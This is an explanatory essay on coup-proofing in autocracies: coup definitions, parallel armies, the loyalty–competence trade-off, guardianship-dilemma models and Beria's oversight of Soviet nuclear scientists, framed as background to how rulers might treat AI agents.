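# Coup-proofing and AI: whether autocrats will treat advanced AI as a rival or as a replacement for people they distrust

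## What coup-proofing is and how rulers do it

Coup-proofing means arranging the army, the security services and other powerful bodies so that a coup is less likely to happen or succeed. Autocrats, rulers who face no fair and competitive elections, have mostly used it on soldiers and police. They may treat advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and the companies that build it, as another rival to contain, or they may welcome obedient AI systems as a replacement for people they distrust.

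### What counts as a coup

A coup is an attempt by people inside the state, usually soldiers or officials, to remove the ruler illegally. Powell and Thyne (2011) settled on a similar definition in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* after comparing how fourteen earlier studies had used the word.

A coup has to target the chief executive. When Nepalese police rose against their officers over bad food rations, their revolt was a mutiny because nobody challenged the prime minister. The plotters have to belong to the state, but they can be civilians. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, led an attempt in 1962 that failed because it lacked support in the army. The act also has to be illegal. A Thai general who bluntly advised his prime minister to step down in 2008 was not attempting a coup, because the law allowed that kind of pressure. A coup does not have to be violent, and most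 are bloodless.

These conditions separate coups from the other ways in which rulers fall. In a revolution, the mass of the population overthrows the ruler. In a civil war, large numbers of people with no post in the government take up arms. If foreign troops overthrow the ruler, it is an invasion, as when Tanzania's army drove out Idi Amin of Uganda in 1979. The CIA helped bring down Iran's prime minister in 1953, but Iranians carried it out, so Powell and Thyne count it as a coup. A ruler who leaves after losing an election has lost office legally. It is also not a coup when a ruler seizes extra powers in breach of the constitution, although people often call this a "self-coup".

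Powell and Thyne found 457 attempts that met this definition in 94 countries between 1950 and 2010. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters took power and held it for at least seven days, and 227 attempts, almost exactly half, succeeded. They concede that seven days is somewhat arbitrary, but some threshold is needed to classify cases like the Soviet plot of August 1991, whose leaders displaced Mikhail Gorbachev for three days. Attempts were most frequent in the mid-1960s and have become rarer since. The count excludes plots and rumors, partly because governments have a motive to invent them to justify repression. It therefore covers only open attempts, though a ruler's fear may have more to do with plots that never got that far.

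Mutinies and coups can be hard to tell apart as they happen. On August 29, 2026, soldiers in Niger fought forces loyal to the military government at the capital's main airport and near the presidential palace. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) calls the event a mutiny. Powell and Thyne tentatively entered it in their data as a coup attempt.

### The five methods

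The best-known list of coup-proofing methods comes from James Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) starts with Iraq, where many observers expected officers to topple Saddam Hussein after a US-led coalition defeated the country in 1991, but they did not. Syria had gone through fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, yet Hafez al-Asad took power in November 1970 and kept it. Quinlivan compared these two governments with the Saudi monarchy and found much the same arrangements in all three.

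He argues that to carry out a coup, a small group inside the state has to seize a few critical points and use them to control everything else. Coup-proofing consists of structures that make this hard to do. The details below describe the three countries as they were in 1999. A US-led invasion removed Saddam in 2003, and rebels drove out Asad's son Bashar in December 2024; neither man fell to a coup by his own officers.

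**Special loyalties.** The ruler fills the posts that matter most in a coup with people tied to him by family, tribe, ethnicity or religion. Such ties are cheap to check and hard to fake, but there are never enough people who have them, and Quinlivan works out the shortage for Syria. The Alawites, the religious minority to which the Asads belong, made up 12 percent of the population, or 120 people in every 1,000. Men aged 20 to 39 were 11.4 percent of Syrians. If every Alawite man of that age joined the security forces, the state would have

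120 × 0.114 ≈ 13.7

Ordinary policing in the United States takes a little over 2 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants, while controlling a population in open conflict, as in Northern Ireland, could take 20. Syria's Alawite minority could just about police the country if its young men did almost nothing else, but it could not also fill a large army. A single division with 10,000 young men needs a community of more than 70,000 people, with every eligible man in uniform. Rulers who want a big army therefore have to recruit people they do not trust, and the remaining coup-proofing methods are largely ways of managing the risk this creates.

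The ruler builds a **parallel army** beside the regular forces, with its own chain of command that bypasses the defense ministry. It has to be loyal, close to the capital and strong enough to fight whichever units turn up there, but it doesn't have to be able to win a civil war. It needs real military equipment so that regular officers considering a coup take it into account. Saudi Arabia's version is the National Guard, which recruits from tribes that stood by the founding king in a revolt in 1929. In the 1970s the government stationed the regular army in purpose-built military cities near the borders and placed large National Guard garrisons between the army and Riyadh.

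Political scientists call it counterbalancing when a ruler sets up armed or security bodies outside the regular army's command so that each can check the others. Erica De Bruin, who wrote a book on counterbalancing, lists presidential guards and militarized police among its usual forms in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021). Niger's presidential guard was one of the forces that fought for the government during a mutiny in August 2026. The mutineers outnumbered the guard, and by ABC News' account they held out at the air base until Russia's Africa Corps, which has perhaps 200 to 300 men in the country, joined the fight against them on the ground and from the air.

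One parallel force may not be enough, since a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him (the "guardianship dilemma"). Hafez al-Asad had put his brother Rifaat in command of the Defense Companies, which by the early 1980s had four brigades and were the largest force in Damascus. When Asad fell seriously ill in late 1983, he began to suspect that Rifaat meant to succeed him. He brought the Special Forces and part of an armored division into the capital to reinforce another elite unit, the Republican Guard. After weeks of confrontation, the brothers met and Rifaat gave way. Asad then shrank the Defense Companies and moved some of their men, probably the reliable Alawites, to the units that had backed him.

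**Several security agencies.** Unlike an army, a security service can bring down a ruler simply by failing to act. Rulers therefore keep several agencies with overlapping duties, an arrangement Quinlivan compares to a market with several sellers of security and one demanding buyer. The agencies watch the army and one another, and each reports to the top by its own route, so an agency that keeps quiet about a plot risks having a competitor report it. In June 1973, Nazim Kzar, the security chief of Iraq's ruling party, nearly seized power despite poor organization and little political support, because he ran the only security service that mattered. Iraq's rulers then created more agencies and kept reshuffling them.

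**Expertise in the regular army.** The ruler tries to raise officers' technical skill while breaking up their loyalty to one another. All three countries built full systems of military schooling, from the cadet academy to the staff college. Quinlivan argues that this training discourages coups because a well-trained officer knows how much force an operation needs. Such an officer assumes the worst about the parallel army and concludes that the plot needs several more units. Each extra unit means more people to approach, and each approach may reach an informer. If, for illustration, every approach carried a 5 percent chance of exposure, a plot that needed ten approaches would stay secret about 60 percent of the time (0.95 to the tenth power), and one that needed forty would stay secret about 13 percent of the time. The argument is plausible, but it is the least well supported of the five because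 Quinlivan cites no case in which trained officers dropped a plot for this reason.

Duplicate armies and agencies are expensive, and their members expect to live better than ordinary soldiers. Saudi Arabia and Iraq paid for this with oil money. Syria had less to spend, so it gave officials opportunities to profit instead. The state controlled import licenses, which were valuable because both essentials and luxuries were scarce, and security officials profited from smuggling across the Lebanese border. Occasional anti-corruption campaigns seem to have aimed only to keep this profiteering within limits. Officials who depended on these privileges had a strong reason to keep the government in power.

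These arrangements reduced the three states' strength against foreign enemies. Shortly before the 1973 war with Israel, Egypt and Syria each received several hundred new T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union. Egypt gave them to the brigades that led its attack across the Suez Canal. Syria gave them to its elite guards and two reserve divisions, and sent its assault divisions in with older equipment. Most of the new Syrian tanks fought only later, in a series of desperate attacks. In Iraq, the two armies were so separate that, according to the chief of staff at the time, the Republican Guard invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge.

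### Tools that later writers add

Quinlivan's list mostly covers which bodies exist and whom they answer to. Later writers pay more attention to careers and communication. Ülgül and Demir, who study Turkish governments' dealings with their army, include promotion by loyalty instead of merit, political indoctrination of cadets, and the frequent rotation, arrest or even execution of officers. Rotation works because an officer who moves every year or two doesn't have time to build a following among the troops.

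Purges remove people who already have a following, but rulers can easily purge the wrong people. Adnan Menderes, Turkey's prime minister in the 1950s, replaced the chief of the general staff, three of the four force commanders and the generals whose loyalty he doubted, because he believed that controlling the top was enough. Lower-ranking officers resented their low pay, his contempt for their commanders and finally his orders to put down student protests, and in May 1960 a group of mid-level officers overthrew him. A ruler can also keep weapons out of reach. Sultan Abdulhamit confined the Ottoman navy to an inlet at Istanbul for about thirty years because he feared it might rise against him.

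Rulers also limit communication within the armed forces. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Coup-proofing Strategies in Turkey and Egypt* describes rulers who forbid joint operations, restrict information sharing and block contact between units of equal rank, so that every line of communication runs upward to the ruler. Two commanders who have never trained together and have no legitimate reason to call each other will find it hard to start a plot.

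Rules that keep the security forces from joining in a coup also stop them from working together against anyone else, and how much a ruler minds depends on what the ruler fears most. According to the Arab Reform Initiative, Egypt's rulers worried mainly about another coup from the officers' coup of 1952 until 2011, and they kept the army, the Interior Ministry and the General Intelligence Service apart and in competition. The 2011 uprising made them fear popular revolt more. After General Abdel Fattah el-Sisi took power in 2013, he made the main intelligence agencies share information and had their chiefs meet regularly. Much of the evidence for this comes from interviews, including one with a former State Security officer. Rulers will evidently loosen coup-proofing when an uprising looks more dangerous than a coup.

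### Which insiders the ruler fears

Who counts as an insider depends on how a dictatorship makes its decisions. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, traced 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 and classified them partly by their "leadership group", the small circle that actually makes the most important decisions and whose support the ruler needs. Under a ruling party or a junta of officers, this circle has enough independent organization to hold the ruler back. Under personalist rule, as in Muammar Qaddafi's Libya, it does not, and one person decides policy and appointments more or less at will, even if that person is a military officer or heads a party, and even if the constitution provides otherwise.

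Rulers of both sorts have reason to fear the people around them. Members of a junta command troops and have used them against their leaders. Military regimes oust their leaders more often than other autocracies do, and fellow officers carry out most of the ousters. Senior members of a ruling party can use its organization to combine against the leader. A personalist ruler has weakened such bodies and so has less to fear from a vote. But the inner circle has also lost any milder way to restrain the ruler, so members who want a change of course may have to remove the ruler.

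The wider record loosely fits this picture. Geddes and colleagues find that only about 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies brought down the regime. In the rest, someone from the same leadership group took over. These changes include rulers who died naturally, so the figures don't measure betrayal, but they do mean that an autocrat's most likely successor is someone already close to power.

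The two types overlap in practice, and Niger has been moving from one toward the other. General Abdourahamane Tchiani took power at the head of a junta in 2023, overthrowing the elected president whose guard he commanded. Salah Ben Hammou, a scholar of coups, recounts in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) that the government has since dissolved all political parties, officers with personal ties to Tchiani have risen to sensitive posts, and Tchiani has become "transitional president" until at least 2030. The challenge in August 2026 came from junior officers and frontline soldiers, who were bearing the losses of a war against jihadists and had little say in how the junta fought it. Ben Hammou argues that concentrating power at the top while the war went badly turned their frustration into opposition within the army. If he is right, rulers have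 to worry about junior officers as well as generals.

### Frontier labs and AI agents

All the bodies described so far consist of people. An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training on very large amounts of data, rather than from rules written by programmers. An AI agent is a system that uses a model to pursue a task over many steps with little supervision, acting through software or machines. For example, it can search files, write and run a program, check the result and correct its mistakes. An AI system's operators are the people who train, host, update or instruct it. A frontier AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains the most capable general-purpose models of its day. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and DeepSeek is a prominent Chinese developer. In late 2026, the strongest publicly available agents often finish software jobs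 that would take a skilled person a day or more, and operators can run them singly or in large teams. The leading labs also have stronger models that they have not released. Operators' methods for keeping agents to their instructions, and for noticing when they deviate, are still imperfect.

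## Why strong protectors are dangerous to the ruler

A ruler deciding how much to entrust to capable AI agents would face a problem that rulers already have with capable people. Political scientists describe one form of it as the guardianship dilemma, which is how strong a force to allow. Hafez al-Asad faced this with his brother's Defense Companies. They call another form the loyalty–competence trade-off, which is whether to appoint an able subordinate who might betray the ruler or a weaker one who is safer but does the job worse. Machiavelli saw both problems in the mercenary captain, because a skilled captain pursues his own greatness and an unskilled one ruins his employer. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites figures from the political scientist Milan Svolik showing that coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships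 between 1945 and 2002.

### The trade-off in numbers

Suppose a ruler stays in power only if the subordinate in charge of security remains loyal and no outside enemy, such as a rebel army or a mass uprising, wins. Then

Survival = (1 − b)(1 − t(1 − r))

where b is the chance that the subordinate betrays the ruler, t is the chance that an outside threat appears, and r is the chance of repelling it. As an illustration, with invented numbers, give an able subordinate b = 0.15 and r = 0.9, and a loyal but weak one b = 0.05 and r = 0.5.

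If the chance of a serious outside attack is low (t = 0.1), the ruler survives with probability 0.84 under the able subordinate and 0.90 under the weak one. If it is high (t = 0.5), the probabilities are 0.81 under the able subordinate and 0.71 under the weak one. This ruler should therefore prefer the able subordinate once t passes about 0.26.

The calculation assumes that the three quantities are independent, and much of the academic dispute is about whether they are. An outside threat might change a subordinate's willingness to betray the ruler, and an able subordinate might decline to use that ability when the ruler needs it.

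### Why able subordinates are more likely to betray

*Dictators and their Viziers* (2011), by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, was the first formal model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies, according to the political scientist Scott Gehlbach. In the model, a ruler hires a vizier, or chief minister, to deal with an enemy. The ruler chooses how competent a vizier to hire and how much to pay, and the vizier chooses whether to serve or betray the ruler.

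Competence here means being well informed. An able vizier is more likely to know how dangerous the enemy is, and so can tell when betrayal is worth the risk. A poorly informed one has to guess, which makes treason less attractive and lets the ruler buy loyalty for less. The ruler still avoids complete fools, because a vizier who cannot recognize a weak enemy wastes money fighting it. So rulers choose mediocre viziers, especially when they are weak and vulnerable themselves. Sonin called this a "toy model" in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), meaning that it gives a rough idea of how things work but is often no use for precise forecasts.

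Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, focuses instead on a subordinate's prospects. The subordinate chooses how loyal to be, which determines the ruler's chance of survival, and also does another job, such as carrying out economic policy. A capable finance minister may be useful to the next government too, while an incompetent one probably owes the post to this ruler and has nowhere else to go, and so has more reason to keep the ruler in power.

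In both models, a subordinate can harm the ruler but can't take the ruler's place. Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja are working on a model in which the subordinate can try to become the ruler through a palace or military coup.

The preference for loyalty can also reinforce itself. In a later model by Egorov and Sonin, repression makes a challenge less likely but raises the stakes for the ruler. The ruler then values loyalty more and competence less, which leads to bad decisions. They have in mind disasters like Mao's Great Leap Forward, where better-informed subordinates could not stop the ruler's decision from taking effect.

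### Whether outside threats make the army more dangerous

The traditional view is that a threatened ruler needs a bigger army and therefore runs a bigger risk of a coup. Svolik's *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* makes a version of this argument about repression. Police and security agencies handle repression from day to day, but they don't have the numbers or equipment to put down tens of thousands of protesters, so soldiers are the ruler's last resort. Svolik argues that the resources soldiers need for this job also enable them to act against the ruler.

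In Svolik's model, a ruler decides how much to rely on the army, and the army demands money, autonomy and a say in policy in return. When mass opposition is weak, the army has little to bargain with. When opposition is very strong, the ruler has to give the officers whatever they want, so they can control the government without a coup. The army is most likely to intervene openly when opposition is between these extremes. The soldiers then threaten to step in, the government tests whether they mean it, and either side may go too far.

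Svolik illustrates this with an elected leader. In 1998, Pakistan's army chief, Jehangir Karamat, proposed a council that would have given the army a permanent role in security policy, which he took to include the economy. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif, then very popular, forced him to resign. In 1999, after his popularity had faded, Sharif tried to dismiss the next chief, Pervez Musharraf, and lost office in a coup. *Contracting on Violence* (Svolik 2013) reports that data from many countries also fit the prediction that military intervention is most likely when threats are at an intermediate level.

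According to McMahon and Slantchev, a general who seizes power inherits the ruler's enemies, which the traditional reasoning leaves out. The officers who overthrew Mali's president in March 2012 still had a Tuareg rebellion to fight.

In their model, a ruler chooses a general's competence, social group and resources. The general then stays loyal or attempts a coup, and whoever ends up in charge faces a foreign or domestic enemy. The army's effective strength, s, is the general's competence multiplied by his resources. The enemy's strength is T, and the strength of the ruler's own guards is set at 1. The army beats the enemy with probability s/(s + T), and a coup beats the guards with probability s/(s + 1). Ruling is worth 1 to the general, and death or prison is worth 0.

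In McMahon and Slantchev's graphs, a general gets 0.25 from serving the ruler and gives up 0.30 to attempt a coup. With an army of strength 4, his choices are as follows.

| | Weak enemy (T = 1) | Strong enemy (T = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the army beats the enemy | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Value of staying loyal | 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20 | 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125 |
| Value of a coup | 0.80 × 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.34 | 0.80 × 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.10 |

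The same general with the same army rebels when the enemy is weak and stays loyal when it is strong. A ruler who knows the size of the threat can set the army's strength accordingly. If the enemy is strong, the ruler can safely give the general an army of strength 4, which is also the best size given its cost. If the enemy is weak, the ruler would prefer a strength of 3 but has to stop at about 2.2 to prevent a coup, which lowers the chance of beating the enemy from 0.75 to 0.69. McMahon and Slantchev prove that when both sides know the threat, the ruler can always find an army strength that keeps the general loyal.

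Coups happen in the model because generals usually know more about the enemy than rulers do. A ruler who expects a strong enemy and builds an army of nearly 4 will suffer a coup if the enemy turns out to be weak. A ruler who expects a weak enemy and builds an army of only 2.2 is safe from the general, but has a 35 percent chance against a strong enemy instead of 50 percent. This dilemma gets worse when the ruler knows less about the threat.

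This would explain why coups are less common in wartime and during international crises, when the danger is plain to everyone. McMahon and Slantchev cite Piplani and Talmadge for the finding on wars and Arbatli and Arbatli for the one on crises. But coups may also be less common at these times because officers at the front have fewer opportunities to plot and are less sure who would join them. Researchers cannot use the statistics to tell these explanations apart because they have no direct measure of how far a ruler and the generals disagree about a threat.

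McMahon and Slantchev also reject the idea that rulers benefit from hiring incompetents. In their model, the ruler always picks the ablest general available, preferably from a group that already does well under the regime, and reduces the danger by limiting the general's resources. An able general costs no more than a bad one, but troops and weapons are expensive and a bad general wastes them. They object that Egorov and Sonin's "competence" has nothing to do with the ability to defeat an enemy. Saving on a bad vizier's pay looks much less attractive if he also loses wars. Their evidence is what happened to Saddam Hussein's senior officers after the Iran–Iraq War, which is a narrow base for a claim about rulers in general.

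I would not want to lean too heavily on this result.

It assumes that the ruler can judge a general's ability and precisely adjust the resources that general controls, and it leaves out how plotters win over other units. An able general with few tanks may still be good at persuading officers who have more.

Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, disputes McMahon and Slantchev's assumption that a general whose side loses to the outside enemy gets nothing. Real armies often survive a change of regime, so soldiers can also be disloyal by standing aside and letting an uprising win.

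Paine's ruler chooses between a competent army and a "personalist" one, which is worse at fighting but whose fate depends on the ruler's. The army then decides whether to stay loyal, attempt a coup or stand aside. Its decision depends on how much it values the current ruler, how strong the outside movement is and how it expects to fare if that movement wins. Paine, in *Supporting Information for "Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma"*, works through the possible cases:

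- If a competent army expects to do badly under the outsiders, the ruler chooses the personalist army against weak movements and the competent one against strong movements. The danger from the competent army is a coup.
- With middling prospects, the ruler again switches to the competent army as the threat grows. Against the strongest movements, however, that army would rather stand aside than attempt a coup.
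- If a competent army expects to do well under the outsiders, the ruler chooses the personalist army however strong the threat is.

A low risk of a coup therefore doesn't always mean the ruler is safe. For some parameter values in the model, the chance of a coup drops to zero as the army's prospects under a new regime improve, because the officers can wait for the protesters to win instead of plotting. The ruler's chance of survival still keeps falling.

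Tunisia fits this account well. President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali kept the army small, underequipped and out of politics, and relied on the police. When protests overwhelmed the police in January 2011, the army's chief of staff, Rachid Ammar, refused to help them, and Ben Ali fled. In Syria, by contrast, Alawite officers had reason to fear that all Alawites would fall with the Asads. Svolik points out that this gave them an incentive to fight hard for the regime.

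The illustrative formula shows how much the disagreement matters. If McMahon and Slantchev are right, b falls when the enemy is dangerous. Cutting the able subordinate's chance of betrayal from 0.15 to 0.10 lowers the threat level at which the ruler should switch to him from t = 0.26 to about 0.13. If Paine is right, r may be much lower than the subordinate's skill suggests. An able subordinate who would stand aside four times out of ten has an effective r of 0.54 instead of 0.9, and the ruler does better with the weak one even if an attack is certain.

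Whether the army stays loyal depends mainly on what would happen to it if the outsiders won. Paine concludes that only radical movements that threaten everyone in the regime make a competent army loyal. Even a strong enemy does not make the generals more reliable if it would keep them on rather than shoot them. This seems more convincing than a rule about the size of the threat, and it explains why Ben Ali's army and Asad's behaved so differently.

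### Whether coup-proofing works

The best evidence concerns counterbalancing. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) combined data on countries' security forces over time with sixteen case studies, and found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance. This is mainly because counterbalancing gives some soldiers an incentive to resist the coup, and less because it makes it harder for different forces to coordinate a plot.

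Counterbalancing does not seem to reduce the number of coup attempts, according to the article's summary by Hamilton College, where De Bruin teaches. De Bruin's 2020 book reaches the same conclusion using data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. De Bruin told Duck of Minerva that the data came from more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, press reports and other sources. In an interview with Hamilton College, De Bruin said that new forces can provoke coups by causing resentment in the army, and that they make an attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. A presidential guard may therefore make a ruler safer once a coup has started without making an attempt less likely.

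McMahon and Slantchev report a more favorable result from Jonathan Powell, who found in 2012 that parallel forces and similar bodies reduce both the risk of a coup attempt and its chance of success. The effect on attempts is hard to establish because rulers who expect a coup have the strongest reason to build a guard. Guards could therefore deter many plots and still be most common where attempts are frequent. De Bruin's finding on coup success is easier to trust because the case studies show soldiers resisting coups.

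Powell also found that armies with more money per soldier are less likely to attempt coups, and that higher military spending does not make coups more likely to succeed. These findings seem reassuring for rulers who want a strong army, but McMahon and Slantchev reply that military budgets combine pay and pensions, which give soldiers a reason to be content, with weapons and training, which make them more dangerous. Data on total spending cannot separate the two effects.

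Holger Albrecht studied coups from 1950 to 2013 in the Middle East and North Africa, the region best known for coup-proofing, and found that the risk stayed high. The long reigns of rulers like Hafez al-Asad are therefore limited evidence that coup-proofing works.

Coup-proofing also makes armies fight worse, as Syria's use of its new tanks in 1973 showed. Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) compares North and South Vietnam, and Iran and Iraq in their war of 1980–88. Where rulers feared coups and restricted training, promotion and communication, their armies fought worse than their equipment and numbers would suggest. Iraq is especially useful evidence because Saddam loosened his controls as the war went badly, and parts of his army then performed much better. McMahon and Slantchev argue that he loosened them because the threat to the state itself made it safer to trust his officers.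 Four countries are too few to estimate an average effect, but the Iraqi case makes it hard to blame the poor results on culture or a lack of weapons.

### What makes a rival power center

A rival power center is a person, organization or system inside the country that could remove the ruler or make the ruler's orders ineffective. Many powerful bodies do not meet this definition. The models and cases suggest a three-part test: capability, independence from the ruler and the ability to coordinate others.

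A protector's capability endangers the ruler only if it matters in a struggle over who rules. Submarines and fighter jets add a great deal to a country's defenses but may be of little use in a coup. A weak force can still be dangerous if the ruler cannot replace it. Tunisia's army was small, but once the police had failed, the army's refusal to act was enough to end Ben Ali's rule.

A security force's independence from the ruler depends mainly on what its members would lose if the ruler fell. Formal authority over them is a poor guide, since Ben Ali personally controlled officers' promotions in Tunisia and his army chief of staff still defied him. A guard recruited from the ruler's own clan may be far better armed than Tunisia's army but less of a threat, because its members would probably lose their posts, and perhaps their lives, along with the ruler.

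The ability to coordinate others matters because few organizations can take over a state alone. De Bruin's evidence suggests that coups often fail when other armed men decide to resist, so a rival has to win them over or persuade them to stay out of the way. A rival can also work through civilians, as Cuba's army chief, Fulgencio Batista, did in 1936. President Miguel Mariano Gómez had criticized the military budget and vetoed a bill that gave the army a larger role in rural schools, so Batista asked Congress to impeach him. Its members expected a coup if they refused, so they removed Gómez, and Batista got a compliant president without having to send troops against Gómez.

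## Secret police in charge of weapons scientists

A ruler who needs physicists has to rely on people he cannot easily check, because it is much harder to tell whether a reactor will work than whether a general has won a battle. Joseph Stalin faced this problem when the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. In the purges of the late 1930s, his secret police had arrested many of the country's best scientists and shot some of them. Physics Today's *The life and fate of a Soviet physicist* recounts how they executed Lev Shubnikov, a 36-year-old pioneer of low-temperature physics, on invented charges of treason in 1937. Stalin now needed the survivors, and he put the head of the secret police in charge of them.

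### Beria takes over the bomb

Lavrenti Beria had run the NKVD, the ministry that controlled the secret police and the prison camps, since 1938. The physicist Igor Kurchatov had led a small Soviet uranium project since 1942 and was unhappy with how little support it got. On September 29, 1944, he wrote to Beria that the state of the work was "completely unsatisfactory" and asked him to step in. So at least one leading scientist wanted the police chief as a patron. Beria took over political responsibility for the project a few months later.

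On August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin created a Special Committee to build the bomb and made Beria its chairman. (The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Lavrentiy P. Beria* dates the appointment to August 7, but the decree is from the 20th.) Of the committee's nine members, only Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa were scientists. David Holloway, the historian who wrote the standard account of the project, said in the museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that by 1951 it employed more than 600,000 people, including about 200,000 mining uranium in Eastern Europe and only about 100,000 in the laboratories and plants.

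Oleg Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, gives several reasons for putting the police in charge of the project: its high priority, the need for absolute secrecy, police managers' ability to get things done, and the NKVD's money, materials and prisoners. At least 15 of the 114 Gulag prison camps supplied labor for nuclear construction. In late 1947 more than 20,000 prisoners were working at Ozersk, the site of the first plutonium plant, and about 10,000 at Sarov, the site of the weapons laboratory. None of Bukharin's reasons concerns a coup. Beria was also good at the job. Yuli Khariton, who ran the Sarov laboratory, thought that Beria "personified evil" in the country's modern history but was also a first-class manager.

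### How the police watched the scientists

State security generals held key management posts in the research institutes and factories. Each nuclear plant also had an official known as "Beria's representative", who served as a kind of deputy director and watched everyone else. One of these men told Khariton at a banquet that he received a great many letters denouncing Khariton. He said not to worry, because he did not believe any of them. Khariton was an easy target because he was Jewish, had taken his doctorate at Cambridge, and had a father whom Lenin had exiled and a mother who lived in Jerusalem.

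The most sensitive work took place in ten closed cities that appeared on no map. One of them, Sarov, covered 232 square kilometers inside a double fence and had 1,400 guards in 1947. Residents could not telephone friends outside, and censors read all their letters. At first they could leave only on business or, rarely, for medical treatment or a family emergency, and the security director had to approve each trip. These limits were far stricter than the ones some Chinese AI researchers now face. The rules loosened in the mid-1950s, but workers who agreed to spend their vacation inside the fence still earned a bonus of half a month's salary.

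Some of the experts were prisoners. Since the 1930s the NKVD had run laboratories staffed by convicted engineers, and the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev worked in one. In the atomic project, the geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky studied the effects of radiation as a prisoner at a police-run laboratory in the Urals. The project also used German and Austrian scientists, and the police kept as many of them as possible in police-run facilities, such as one at Sukhumi on the Black Sea. The police kept the Germans away from weapons work and made them wait two years before going home. Bukharin writes that returning Germans still gave Western intelligence much of its first information about the project.

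The police also limited what each person knew. Mikhail Gladyshev, who ran the plutonium purification shop at Ozersk, put plutonium paste into a box and sent it on without knowing how much the box contained. He recalled that the secrecy sometimes endangered workers. Kurchatov received stolen American documents that he could not show to most of his staff, so he passed on what he had learned without naming the source. His colleagues thought that he had extraordinary intuition, or that a second team was working on the same problem.

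Most of the Soviet secret police's controls on weapons scientists make sense as protection against spies, although much of the system also resembles coup-proofing, with its informers, separate reporting lines and blocked contact between colleagues. The closed cities and the secrecy stayed after the leadership removed Beria in 1953 and many police officers lost their posts.

The United States also watched its weapons scientists. Army counterintelligence officers tapped the telephone of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, opened his mail and had him followed, because he had friends and relatives who had been Communists. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, still insisted in July 1943 on giving him a security clearance because he thought the project needed him. The officers were worried about Soviet spies, not a coup, and with good reason, since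 the physicist Klaus Fuchs was soon sending the design of the plutonium bomb from Los Alamos to Moscow. Surveillance of scientists is therefore poor evidence that a ruler sees them as rivals.

The Soviet physicists had a capability that Stalin badly needed, but they were not his rivals, because they commanded no troops, lived behind fences and could barely talk to colleagues at other sites. They could still have hurt him by working badly, a danger that Beria took very seriously.

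### Checking work that Beria did not understand

When Kurchatov started up the first experimental reactor in December 1946, Beria asked how he could be sure it was running. On another visit he asked how he could know a lump of metal was plutonium. The physicist Anatoly Alexandrov told him to feel it, because plutonium is warm. Beria objected that someone might have heated it. Alexandrov invited him to stay all night and see that it did not cool down, and Beria walked off.

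A better way for Beria to check the scientists' work was to ask someone who had seen American bombs explode. The physicist Mikhail Meshcheryakov had been an official observer at the American nuclear tests of 1946, so at the first Soviet test, on August 29, 1949, his superiors stationed him a few kilometers from the explosion. Shortly afterward Beria drove up and asked him whether it had looked the same as the American ones.

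Duplicate teams were a more systematic check. In 1948 the project's leaders set two groups to work on a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon set off by an atomic bomb. Only Yakov Zeldovich's group received Fuchs's intelligence about early American ideas. The other was Igor Tamm's group, which included the young Andrei Sakharov. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing Holloway's book for The New York Review of Books in 1995, describes how Tamm's group checked the Zeldovich design and concluded that it would not work. Sakharov then proposed a different design, and both groups adopted it. Overseers who could not follow the calculations could still compare the two groups' conclusions.

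Kozhevnikov (1991) suggests in *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government* that Beria may have duplicated tasks to keep the scientists dependent on central authority. That is possible, but the Americans also pursued several routes to the bomb at once because they did not know which would succeed.

Rewards depended on results. Stalin promised the leading scientists country houses and cars, and gave them many honors when the 1949 test succeeded. It is less certain how they would have been punished for failure. According to a well-known story, Beria drew up a list before the test of who would be shot and who would be imprisoned if it failed. Peierls reports that such a list existed, as does Lyons in a 1995 review of *Stalin and the Bomb*. Holloway said in 2018 that nobody had ever found the list and that he did not think the story was true. He did think that the scientists would have suffered badly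 if they had failed, and that they knew it.

Beria could be lenient with people he needed. When the physicist Lev Altshuler openly defended genetics, which the Communist Party had condemned, party investigators came to Sarov to deal with him. Khariton told Beria that the laboratory could not spare him. Beria asked whether Altshuler was really needed, Khariton said yes, and Altshuler kept his job.

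### Kapitsa's quarrel with Beria

Kapitsa was the one senior scientist who challenged this arrangement in writing. He had worked at Cambridge for thirteen years, until the Soviet government refused to let him return after a visit home in 1934. By 1945 he ran a physics institute and a government agency for producing oxygen, and he regularly wrote long letters to Stalin.

On October 3, 1945, the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa complained to Stalin about Beria's rudeness and asked to leave the atomic bomb project. He argued that scientists should have a standing like that of the patriarch who once stood beside the emperor. On November 25 he wrote again, saying that Beria held the conductor's baton but that a conductor also has to understand the score, and "in this respect Beria is weak". In a postscript he asked Stalin to show Beria the letter, which Stalin did. In December Stalin released Kapitsa from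 the Special Committee.

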